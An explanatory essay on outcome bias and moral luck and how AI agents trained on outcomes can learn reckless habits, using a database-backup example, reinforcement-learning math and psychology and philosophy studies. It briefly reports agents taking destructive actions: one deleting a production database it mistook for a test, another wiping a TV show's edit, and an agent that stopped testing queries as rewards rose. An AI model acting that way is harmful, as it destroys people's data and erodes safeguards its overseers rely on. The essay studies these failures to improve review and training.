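# Outcome bias and moral luck when AI systems learn risk judgement from consequences

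## Decisions, outcomes and learning from reward

People who act under uncertainty control their choices but only partly control the results. A surgeon can choose the operation with the best odds and still lose the patient, and a driver can run a red light and get home early. People tend to judge such choices partly by their results, which psychologists call outcome bias. Philosophers debate moral luck, the related practice of judging people differently for something that chance decided. Many AI systems now learn what to do from the results of their past actions, so chance can shape their judgement too. If a reckless action succeeds, as reckless actions often do, the system may learn to repeat it.

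### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision analysts study how to choose well when results are uncertain, and they treat the difference between a good decision and a good outcome as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards as saying that every real decision is a bet, and that judging it "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". They add that information learned only afterwards does not affect how good the decision was.

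Decision quality means how good a choice was given what the decision-maker knew, or should have known, when making it. Including what they should have known makes it possible to fault someone who never looked. Decisions and outcomes can each be good or bad, and the statistician Mark Otto names the four combinations in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026). A good decision with a good outcome is a deserved win. A good decision with a bad outcome is a bad beat, the poker term for losing with the better hand. A bad decision that ends badly is just deserts, and one that ends well is dumb luck. Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the decision-maker is rewarded before anyone has noticed that the reasoning was poor.

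The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* gives everyday examples of the two mismatched cases. Someone applies for a job they really want and does not get it, but applying was still the right decision, and they would do it again. Someone else makes the poor decision to save nothing for years, but avoids the consequences because their first big unexpected bill, for a tree that fell on the car, happens to arrive the day after an inheritance.

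Outcomes still carry information about decisions, because better decisions lead to better outcomes on average, as the Foundation also points out. But a person usually sees one case, not the average. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) uses the example of poker, where the right play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance of winning is only 51%. A player who makes that play every time will lose nearly half of those hands. Winnings over thousands of hands show who plays well, but the result of one hand is very little evidence. Poker players use "resulting" as a disparaging word for judging a play by who won the pot.

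### The backup example

A software agent may have to change a live database, for example by altering the structure of a table. It can first make a backup, which takes 10 minutes. One change in 50 corrupts the data, so the hazard rate, the probability that a given action causes the harm in question on one occasion, is 1 in 50. If the agent made a backup, restoring the data takes no time. If it did not, someone has to rebuild the data, which takes 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours.

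| | Change goes well (49 in 50) | Change corrupts the data (1 in 50) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up first | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Skip the backup | 0 minutes | 3,000 minutes | 60 minutes |

The expected time lost is the sum of the time lost in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. For skipping, that is 49/50 × 0 plus 1/50 × 3,000, or 60 minutes, so skipping loses six times as much time on average as backing up. An agent that knows these numbers and skips anyway makes a bad decision every time, including the 49 times in 50 when nothing happens.

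On those 49 occasions, though, skipping the backup looks like the better choice, because the agent finishes 10 minutes sooner and the data are intact. Someone comparing the two habits run by run would typically see skipping save 10 minutes 49 times and lose 2,990 minutes once. The loss can also take a long time to happen. If the changes are independent, an agent that never makes a backup has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 changes without any corruption.

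Taking 10 minutes to make a backup never ends in disaster, but in 49 runs out of 50 the backup turns out to have been unnecessary. The careful choice looks wise only in the run where the change goes wrong.

The agent doesn't need to be very sure of the 1 in 50 figure. A backup is worth making whenever the hazard rate is above 10/3,000, or 1 in 300, so it would still be worth making if the true rate were five times lower than the agent believes. Lower stakes would change the answer more easily. On a throwaway copy, where losing the data would mean losing a few minutes, skipping the backup is a good decision.

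Agents do get this wrong in practice. The AI model Claude Opus 5 mistook a working environment for a test one and destroyed the database, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian trade-press report whose title quotes the agent's admission of blame. Backups saved only part of the data. The same action might have been harmless in a real test database, so the quality of the decision depends largely on whether the agent should have checked. Another agent, with access to a production server, reportedly wiped the finished season of a television show weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Both cases reached the press because something broke, whereas an agent that skips a backup without causing harm goes unreported. These reports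 therefore show that the harmful outcome happens, but give almost no evidence of how often. The 1 in 50 figure is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

### Learning from consequences

If nobody gives the agent those numbers, it could still try both habits and see how they turn out. This is the approach of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores for its behaviour. The field is linked to decision analysis through the engineer Ronald Howard, who coined the term "decision analysis" and had earlier invented policy iteration, a procedure for finding the best long-run rule of action. INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a tribute by Howard's colleagues, names policy iteration as one of the foundations of reinforcement learning.

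In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that takes an action in an environment. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number for how good that state is. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights.

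The return is the total reward over one run. If the reward in the backup example is minus the minutes lost, a run with a backup has a return of −10, a run that skips it and goes well has a return of 0, and a run that skips it and goes badly has a return of −3,000. (Many definitions also shrink rewards that arrive later, which makes no difference in so short a run.) The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Backing up has an expected return of −10, which is higher than the −60 for skipping it. The official goal of reinforcement learning therefore matches the decision analyst's standard.

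The agent, however, observes only actual returns, one at a time, and never the expected return. Each actual return depends on both the agent's actions and events outside its control. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) illustrates this with two people who each buy a lottery ticket and pick their favourite numbers. One of them wins a million dollars. The winner's choice of numbers did lead to the prize, but both choices had the same expected reward, and the draw alone made the difference. The credit assignment problem is to work out how much each action contributed to a later reward. This is easy enough for a lottery ticket but much harder when an agent takes many actions before any reward arrives.

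One of the earliest methods for improving a policy, REINFORCE, dates from 1992 and shows the mechanism plainly. The policy begins with some probability of each action, perhaps half and half between backing up and skipping. The agent does a run, and the algorithm records the actions and the return. For each action taken, it then works out which way to shift the weights to make that action more probable, and it scales the shift by the return of the whole run:

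$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, $G$ is the return, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the update makes actions that lead to high returns more probable and actions that lead to low returns less probable.

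"Lead to" overstates what the formula represents, because it contains the actions and the return but not which actions caused the return. Every action in the run shares the same $G$, so a skipped backup gets as much credit as the careful edit that came after it. In practice, engineers usually subtract a baseline, the return expected in that situation, so that a better-than-expected run makes its actions more probable. A run in which the agent skips the backup and nothing breaks is better than expected. Averaged over enough runs, the rare −3,000 outweighs the zeros, and the updates favour making backups. But each time the agent skips the backup, there is a 49 in 50 chance that the update will favour skipping again.

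The reward can come from a person who scores good behaviour up and bad behaviour down, as Santana (2025) describes in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. For agents built on large language models, a common source is an automatic check of the result. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, treats these models as learnable policies that make a series of decisions, whereas earlier work mostly treated them as generators of a single reply. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the agent alternates between reasoning and using tools until it gives a final answer, then receives one reward for the whole run based on whether that answer is right.

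Under that kind of scoring, a run in the database example earns 1 if the database works at the end and 0 if it does not. Backing up scores 1 every time, and skipping the backup scores 0.98 on average. The two habits differ sixfold in expected time but only by 0.02 in expected reward, because a pass-or-fail score does not count the 3,000 minutes.

### Two routes from a result to later behaviour

A language model has no memory between runs. Van Duijn and colleagues compare it to a mathematical function, because after training, any new information has to come in through the input. The harness, the code wrapped around the model, supplies that information. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes "two routes" by which experience can influence what an agent does next. Engineers can train the model on its past runs, which changes the weights.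 Alternatively, the harness can keep something from those runs and place it in the context, the text that the model reads before it acts.

The harness may keep a full record of an earlier attempt or a lesson, which is a note that the agent writes from a past run and reads before a later one. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three systems that learn this way, with the weights frozen and only success or failure as feedback after each training task. ReasoningBank condenses finished runs into memory items and retrieves the most similar one for a new task. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the agent's standing instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, the memory files and even the code that controls the agent. These methods are attractive because an edited note takes effect on the next task, while retraining a large model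 after every session would be far too expensive. However, they can also give one lucky run more influence over what the agent does next. A single training update usually changes the weights only a little, but a note that backups are unnecessary on a particular database can be enough to make the agent skip them the next time it reads the note.

Mirtaheri and colleagues compared reinforcement learning on the weights with replaying past attempts in the context, using a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four environments. Without any learning, the model succeeded 28.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that to 37.0%, the best replay method to 49.4%, and the best combination of the two to 51.6%. In one environment, the agent had to repair faulty database queries and could test queries before submitting an answer. As past attempts built up in its context, it increasingly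 submitted without testing. Its success rate there still rose, from 28.5% to 32.7%, though it also submitted more wrong answers. Adding reinforcement learning brought back much of the testing.

Skipping a test query is less serious than skipping a backup, since the attempt merely fails and nothing breaks. Still, a safeguard disappeared while the average score went up. The best replay method also kept only successful attempts. In the backup example, a memory built this way would contain the runs in which skipping the backup went well and omit the one in which it went badly.

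Suppose an agent skips the backup, changes the database and finds the data intact. It has a high return and may have a note to write about the run. What it should conclude about skipping backups depends on how well it already knew the risk, as Baron and Hershey's example with playing cards shows. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown make-up learns something about the proportion of red ones, but someone who knows that the deck is ordinary, and puts each card back, learns nothing about it. An agent may know the hazard rate of its database changes as well as a player knows an ordinary deck, or it may have no idea, and most agents are probably somewhere in between.

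## Outcome bias in how people rate decisions

Baron and Hershey ran five experiments to test for outcome bias. They told raters everything the decision-maker knew, including the odds, so any difference in scores between the lucky and unlucky versions of a decision could only be bias. Outside the laboratory, raters usually know less than the decision-maker did, so a bad result can be reasonable evidence that the choice was careless.

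### Baron and Hershey's experiments

In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases. One was about a 55-year-old man who had stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other. The instructions reminded students to judge the quality of the thinking. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable).

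The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. When the patient made the decision himself, the gap was smaller, with scores of 1.00 and 0.75. The gap averaged 0.70 over all seven matched pairs of cases. One pair, in which a physician ordered a worthless test for a foot infection, showed no bias, as students rated the decision about the same whether or not the infection cleared up.

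Each student saw both versions of a case, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably reduced the effect. Students gave equal ratings in 46% of the pairs. Where the ratings differed, students rated the successful version higher almost five times as often as the failed one.

The next three experiments used wider scales and other ways of closing off hidden information.

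| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Average gap between good and bad outcomes | Gap as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Medical cases | 20 | Decision, −3 to 3 | 0.70 | 12% |
| 2. Medical cases | 41 | Decision, −30 to 30 | 3.50 to 4.97, by type of case | 6–8% |
| 3. Monetary gambles | 40 | Decision, −30 to 30 | 9.91 | 17% |
| 4. Medical cases | 29 | Decision, −30 to 30 | 2.90 | 5% |
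| 4. Medical cases | 25 of the 29 | Physician's future competence, 0 to 100 | 3.41 | 3% |

The gambles are the most important cases, because a student reading about a physician might suspect that the physician knew something the student didn't. In the third experiment, a man chooses between $200 for sure and an 80% chance of $300. The students were to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided the gamble and that the man knew nothing relevant that they didn't. The students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost.

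Students' ratings also depended on how the option the man rejected would have turned out. When he took the $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if they learned that it would have won. A reviewer with the same bias would rate an agent's decision to make a backup lower if the database change then went through without trouble.

In Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. They asked 111 students to imagine another student choosing decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck was ordinary, and the other was a "mystery deck" with unknown proportions of red and black. In two of the four conditions, the other student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching makes sense after a black card, which suggests that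 the mystery deck is short of red ones. It makes less sense after a red card, because the mystery deck then looks better. So the student who lost both draws had chosen better than the student who won both.

The participants nevertheless preferred the winner. They said how much they would pay, or would need to be paid, to let the other student make two more choices for them. After a win, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose and 1 became less willing; after a loss, 3 became more willing and 12 less. In each condition, about half did not change their minds. Each participant saw only one outcome, so showing people both outcomes cannot fully explain the bias in the earlier experiments.

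The cause of outcome bias is less clear. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death on the operating table draws attention to the arguments against operating. In their second experiment, students rated the importance of each argument. They gave more weight to the arguments in favour after a good outcome, but only when a physician had decided on surgery. The outcome didn't have this effect when the patient decided or when the decision was about a diagnostic test, although outcome bias appeared in those cases too. Baron and Hershey also suggested that people overextend a usually reliable rule that bad results are a sign of bad decisions.

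### The 2023 replication

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered the main tests, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. They also changed the design so that each participant read only one version, in which either the physician or the patient decided and the operation either succeeded or failed. Before rating the decision, participants had to answer four questions correctly, including ones about who decided, what share of patients die and whether the operation succeeded.

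On average, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure, and the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90. These gaps correspond to Cohen's *d* values of 1.10 and 0.77, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. In the original experiment, the values were 0.53 and 0.21.

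The bias clearly exists in this case, but the new figures may overstate it. Aiyer and colleagues point out that asking people whether the operation succeeded just before they rate the decision may make them think more about the result. Some participants also objected to the physician deciding at all, more of them after a failure (29) than after a success (16), which may have widened the gap in ratings. Even after a failure, the average rating stayed above zero, so people approved less but did not, on average, call the decision wrong.

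*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions, shows a similar result in a larger sample. In its version of the heart-surgery case, participants rated the decision 1.66 on average after success and 0.88 after failure. In a later wave, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. The published wording gives death rates of 8% and 2%, and their order suggests that the operation that failed had the lower rate. If so, participants gave the lower rating to the decision with better odds.

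None of these comparisons of the surgery case included a group that heard no outcome, so they can't show whether success raises a rating, failure lowers it, or both. This gap matters for an agent that skips its backups, because we need to know how much undeserved credit it gets for a lucky run.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants to rate how responsible the decision-maker was for the decision, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings averaged 6.01 after success and 5.51 after failure, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Patients who decided for themselves were rated more responsible than physicians (5.95 against 5.56). In older research, by contrast, people held a driver more responsible when an accident did more damage. But responsibility can mean credit as well as blame, and participants may have been thinking of credit when the patient recovered. Even blame may not reflect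 a judgement of the decision, because someone can have reasons to punish a harmful result without thinking the decision was any worse.

### Whether people think outcomes should count

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their first experiment whether they ought to have taken the outcome into account. One was unsure, and seven said no but still showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had not used the outcome, but each had rated successful decisions higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points.

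The fourth experiment counted decision ratings only from people who said that the outcome should not affect their ratings. Hospital staff carried out the operation and the physician had no say in who did it, so surgical skill could not justify using the outcome to judge the decision. The bias shrank to 5% of the scale. A few people defended using outcomes, and some of them seemed to regard luck as a lasting trait. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

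The replication found the opposite on this question. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, participants averaged above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", and only 44 leaned towards no. The difference may come from the design, because students who have read the same case with two endings can see that only the ending changed, while someone who has read one ending has nothing to compare it with. Online participants may also think differently from students at an American university.

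Many people who show outcome bias therefore disagree with decision analysts about what makes a decision good, or have never considered the matter, so they are not breaking a rule they accept. The 44 who did accept the rule rated the decision at 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure, a *d* of 0.64. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08, but the result supports Baron and Hershey's finding that agreeing with the principle isn't enough to prevent the bias.

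### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias changes how good a decision seems, while hindsight bias changes how probable the result seems to have been. Baron and Hershey describe the 1975 experiments in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff established hindsight bias. People read a scenario and estimated the probabilities of its possible endings. Those who already knew the ending, and had to answer as if they did not, gave it a higher probability than those who did not know it.

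Suppose two reviewers look at a run in which the agent skipped the backup and the data survived. The first correctly remembers that the risk was 1 in 50 but approves of the choice because the data survived, which is outcome bias. The second now recalls the risk as 1 in 500, which is hindsight bias. At that rate, skipping would lose 6 minutes on average, less than the 10 minutes a backup takes, so the second reviewer also approves, reasoning correctly from a wrong number. A written record of the original estimate would correct the second reviewer but not the first, who already remembers the risk correctly.

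Experimenters can separate outcome bias from hindsight bias by controlling the probability. Baron and Hershey told participants the probability, so they didn't need to estimate it, and measured how they rated the decision. Fischhoff didn't state the probability and measured participants' estimates of it. To look for both biases at once, an experimenter could tell every reviewer that the hazard rate is 1 in 50, vary only the ending, and ask them to rate the decision and to say how probable corruption was beforehand. If the ratings differ but the probabilities agree, hindsight bias cannot explain the difference.

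Even when a study states the probability, raters may not believe it, as Baron and Hershey concede. The replication's check questions show that participants had registered the 8% death rate, but they could still have suspected that this patient was at higher risk. The roulette gambles address this objection better, because a loss gives no evidence about the odds on a fair wheel, yet these gambles produced the largest gap in the table.

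### Basketball coaches after narrow losses

People who rate a stranger's decision on a questionnaire have nothing at stake, and they might be more careful if they did. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price tested this on coaches in the NBA, the top American basketball league. They looked at whether a coach changed the starting line-up, the five players who begin a game, after winning or losing the previous game.

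Coaches have good reason to change their line-ups more often after heavy defeats, since a large margin is evidence about the team. If they were responding only to that evidence, the chance of a change should fall smoothly between a ten-point loss and a ten-point win. Instead, it drops abruptly between a one-point loss and a one-point win. Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that in over 20,000 games, coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. A release from the researchers' university, BYU's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, gives a larger difference, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. Those fractions imply that a change was about 33% more likely after a narrow loss, but the release may have rounded them or counted more games as narrow.

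Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical win rates over the five games before and the five games after. The economists use this to answer the objection that even a one-point loss is slightly worse news than a one-point win, so a coach who reacts to it may be learning something. The later games are weak evidence on their own, because the losing coaches had already reacted and good changes could have hidden a real difference, but the earlier games do not have this problem. In the economists' model, the changes also appear to have done harm, adding about one loss per team each season.

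Their neatest test uses free throws, the unopposed shots taken after a foul. A coach can do almost nothing about how well the other team shoots them, and a team's luck with them does not carry over from game to game. Bookmakers cannot predict this luck either, as it has almost no correlation with the margin they expect, but it strongly affects the final margin. When opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was still about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but the coach had nothing to learn from the opponents' free-throw shooting.

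Coaches also revised their line-ups more after losses that everyone expected. Together these results greatly weaken the objection, at least as an explanation for the sudden jump. They do not prove that the coaches themselves misjudged their line-ups, because a coach who knows the loss was bad luck might still make a change to satisfy an owner who fires losing coaches. In that case the owner has the outcome bias, and the coach is responding sensibly to it.

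The pattern also appears outside the NBA. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) reported it among professional football coaches in a working paper. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA result and found the same bias in the top women's league, in college basketball and in the NFL, the professional American football league. They also found that the bias has weakened over time in some instances.

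### Attempts to reduce the bias

Teaching people about decisions does not seem to be enough to prevent outcome bias. The students in the card experiment were taking Baron's course on thinking and decision making, and they still preferred the lucky chooser.

Asking raters to reflect did not help in a recent medical experiment either. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) tested 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners with six written cases. In each, the trainee settled on one diagnosis without considering or testing for another plausible one. A trainee might treat a breathless patient for pneumonia without thinking of a blood clot in the lung. The patient then either recovered or turned out to have the condition the trainee had missed.

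For the same oversight, supervisors gave the trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so the average score was a pass only when the patient recovered. The supervisors then wrote feedback and scored the trainee again, and the gap stayed the same. Of that feedback, 97% concerned the trainee's process rather than the result, so reading it would not have revealed the bias. Because the cases stated no probabilities, hindsight bias may account for part of the gap. Van Sassen and colleagues also note that earlier attempts to warn reviewers against the influence of outcomes had not worked.

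Expertise may reduce outcome bias, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) showed 212 people three hospital incidents, varying only whether the patient suffered little or no harm, severe harm or death. Ratings of the staff's responsibility rose from 2.99 out of 5 for the mildest outcome to 3.25 for the worst. Experts in patient safety blamed staff less than the public did, and Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. But the share of experts recommending punitive measures rose from 14.6% after little or no harm to 24.4% after a death, while among the public it rose from 25% to 34%. Both increases are close to ten percentage points, so on this measure the experts were more lenient overall but about as sensitive to the outcome as the public. The comparison is rough because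 the study included only 41 experts.

More promising methods change what raters see or think about before they score a decision. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others, who reduced the bias by drawing attention to the decision-maker's intentions before asking for an evaluation. Baron and Hershey's students saw both endings and often rated the decision the same for each, which suggests that picturing the other ending before scoring could help a reviewer. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, a review for surgeons, recommends examining good outcomes as well as complications and asking whether the team was right for the right reasons. None of the studies described here tested that advice, but it addresses the case that ordinary reviews miss, where a poor decision turns out well.

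The most direct remedy is to hide the outcome until the rater has finished. Lea and colleagues list this among the methods researchers should test for use in investigations. Van Sassen and colleagues consider it neither feasible nor desirable in everyday medical training, partly because supervisors who know of a bad outcome give more of the specific criticism that trainees can learn from. Hiding the outcome should be easier with a software agent, because its actions are usually recorded. A reviewer could read the log up to the moment before the database change, see that there is no backup, and score the decision. The reviewer would then check whether the data survived and use that result to reconsider the 1 in 50 estimate, but not the score.

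## Moral luck and blame for chance results

A reviewer who scores a decision before seeing its result assumes that luck should not count, though people often count it when they assign blame or punishment. In an example from a grant abstract on Grantome, a database of research funding, two drunk drivers fall asleep at the wheel. The one who hits a tree can expect a ticket and a suspended licence, while the one who kills a person can face years in prison. The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "moral luck" in 1976, and Thomas Nagel's reply gave the problem the form that most later writers use.

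### Three claims that conflict

Nagel's argument starts from the control principle. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 15*, a set of philosophy course notes, puts it this way: people cannot be morally assessed for what is due to factors beyond their control. It follows that two people deserve the same assessment if they differ only in such factors. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, illustrate the conflict with Sally and John, who drink the same amount and then drive home. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies, and John arrives without incident. Three claims about them all seem plausible:

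1. Two people are equally to blame if they differ only in factors beyond their control.
2. Sally and John differ only in factors beyond their control.
3. Sally is more to blame than John.

Any two of these rule out the other one, so at least one must be false.

Many philosophers deny that Sally is more to blame, but they can still say that she, unlike John, has a death to answer for. Michael Zimmerman, for example, holds that someone like Sally is responsible for more things without being more to blame. The difficulty, as Nagel pointed out, is that luck also determines which temptations people face and much of their character. Refusing to judge people for anything that depends on luck would therefore leave very little to judge them for.

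Others accept moral luck and give up the control principle. Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and people would think less of him if he shrugged it off. The example shows that results can matter to how people should feel about what they have done. But the driver did nothing wrong, so his case gives little support to the idea that Sally is more to blame than John.

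Another reply is that real drivers differ in more than luck. Someone who hits a child was probably driving faster or paying less attention than someone who did not. The accident is therefore evidence of carelessness, so blaming people for results could be a sensible habit. This reply doesn't apply to Sally and John, who are equally drunk and equally careless in the story.

The backup example has the same structure. Two agents know that one change in 50 corrupts the data, both skip the backup, and one loses the data. Their decisions were equally bad. If neither had known how often changes corrupt the data, the loss would be some evidence that the rate is high, but that evidence would apply to both agents' decisions.

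### Judging one case or two

Philosophers usually assumed that almost everyone blames Sally more. Kneer and Machery tested this with two stories in which a mother leaves her two-year-old son beside a bath while she answers the phone. After five minutes, Anna comes back to find her son dead in the water, while Beth finds hers standing where she left him. Some participants read one story and others read both. In a second pair of stories, a toymaker does not test the paint from a new supplier that has had problems with lead. In one, three children die, and in the other, the paint turns out to be safe.

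| | Bath: gap when each person read one story (*d*) | Bath: same rating when people read both | Toymaker: gap when each person read one story (*d*) | Toymaker: same rating when people read both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% | 0.36 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 87% | 0.33 | 83% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% | 1.07 | 55% |

People who read only one story judged the unlucky person more harshly. Most of those who read both stories rated the two people equally on wrongness and blame, but a large minority still wanted to punish the unlucky person more.

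Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle doesn't arise, because so few people believe that the unlucky person is more to blame. That goes too far, since a philosopher could defend the claim without appealing to its popularity. But its main support was that nearly everyone supposedly found it obvious, and these results remove much of that support.

People who read both stories may just have guessed that they were supposed to be consistent. Kneer and Machery partly addressed this by giving another group a single story with two endings, and by asking people about the principle without any story. About three quarters agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind are equally to blame, whatever happens by chance afterwards. Most participants in Aiyer and colleagues' surgery experiment thought the outcome should count, but they had read only one ending.

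The wording of a question also affects whether blame depends on luck. In the psychologist Fiery Cushman's 2008 experiments, people judged how wrong an action was mainly by how much the agent wanted and expected harm (Kupfer, 2026, *Mental states*). Their judgements of blame depended on the outcome, much as their judgements of punishment did, whereas Kneer and Machery found that judgements of blame were more like judgements of wrongness. A likely reason is that Cushman asked how much blame someone deserved, which people may take to be about the harm, while Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy someone was for a specific act. On a form for reviewing agents, reviewers should therefore rate how blameworthy it was to skip the backup, rather than how much blame the agent deserves.

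### Inflated probabilities and three remedies

Reviewers can rarely compare a case with an identical one that ended without harm, so it matters why people judge single cases more harshly after harm. In a further experiment with the bath stories, participants put the probability of an accident at 59% on average if the child had died and 47% if he had not. They did not think Anna had known more than Beth about the danger, but they thought more strongly that she should have known.

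Kneer and Skoczeń (2023), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, followed this up in ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In their main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers near a river that flooded two years earlier. She decides that it won't flood this year and spends the flood protection money on new kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other an unexpected downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children.

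When the flood happened, participants judged it to have been more probable and thought the farmer had less reason to rule it out. They also rated her as more negligent, meaning she should have been aware of a substantial risk, and more blameworthy. Once Kneer and Skoczeń controlled for participants' judgements of her reasons and negligence, the outcome had no significant further effect on blame, but about two thirds of its effect on punishment remained.

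Such an analysis relies on correlations between people's answers, so it can't show which judgement came first. People who already want to blame the farmer might raise their estimate of the risk to justify it. The tests of remedies are better evidence, because they change what people think about the probability and then measure blame.

| Remedy | What participants did | Gap in blame (*d*), without and with the remedy | Gap in punishment (*d*), without and with the remedy |
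|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating first | Estimated the risk before learning the outcome | 0.70, 0.56 | 1.18, 0.83 |
| Considering both endings | Read both endings, then learned which one happened | 0.94, 0.48 | 1.22, 0.44 |
| Expert figure | Read an expert's statement that the chance of a flood was 5% | 0.70, 0.38 | 1.18, 0.63 |

When Kneer and Skoczeń combined these results with those from a second story, about a man speeding through a junction, considering both endings and hearing from an expert each significantly reduced the effect on blame, but estimating the probability first did not. With the expert's figure, people's ratings of the farmer's negligence also no longer differed significantly between the two endings, which supports the idea that inflated probabilities cause much of the extra blame. But some extra blame remained, and over half the participants still put the probability above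 the 5% they had just read.

A reviewer's own earlier guess may therefore protect only weakly against hindsight. It would probably be better to tell the reviewer that the hazard rate is 1 in 50, if it has been measured, and to describe both what happened and what could have happened.

### When an outcome is fair evidence of negligence

Kneer and Skoczeń argue that the inflated probabilities are a bias. They reason that if people believed a flood showed the earlier risk to be higher, they should give different probabilities for two farms when they see both, one flooded and one dry. About 80% of participants gave the two farms probabilities within five points of each other. But a rational reader would also rate the farms alike, because someone who sees both has seen one flood and one dry season in the same conditions, and that evidence applies equally to both farms.

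*Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin, 2023) suggests that people may be reasonable to update their views after learning the result. In the study's story, a man called Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs and attacks a figure in his daughter's bedroom. A reader who learns that the figure was a burglar may never think of anyone else who could have been there. A reader who learns that it was the daughter's boyfriend, whom she had given keys, notices a danger that was there all along and realises that Garmess should have checked.

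But even when a bad result is a good reason to raise an estimate of the risk, it does not always justify more blame. Kneer and Machery point out that law and ethics normally define negligence by how probable the harm was when the person acted. A flood may be a good reason to raise an estimate of how often the river floods, but it counts against the farmer only if she already had a reason to expect it. The flood two years earlier gave her such a reason, whether or not the river rose again. Likewise, a corrupted database may show that changes are riskier than anyone thought, but the agent is at fault for not knowing that only if it could have found out by checking.

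### Punishment for careless harm

Even when people agree that two acts were equally wrong, they often punish only the one that caused harm. In their second experiment, Nobes and colleagues gave 241 people versions of the Garmess story in which he had a gun, had a baseball bat or was unarmed and just called out. The story ended with either the boyfriend dying or a burglar running off unhurt. Participants rated Garmess's negligence from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.96 with the gun, 5.06 with the bat and 1.31 when he was unarmed.

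Most participants punished Garmess severely only if they thought he was negligent and the boyfriend died. They punished him very little if he was unarmed and the startled boyfriend died by falling down the stairs. They also gave him little or no punishment if the burglar escaped unhurt, almost regardless of how negligent they thought Garmess had been.

The two endings differ both in whether the visitor was innocent and in whether anyone died, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of harm. An earlier experiment by Nobes and Martin gives a cleaner comparison. A driver steers through a pile of leaves that hides either some sticks or two children. 3.1% of participants would jail her for running over the sticks, but 79.8% would jail her for at least several months for running over the children.

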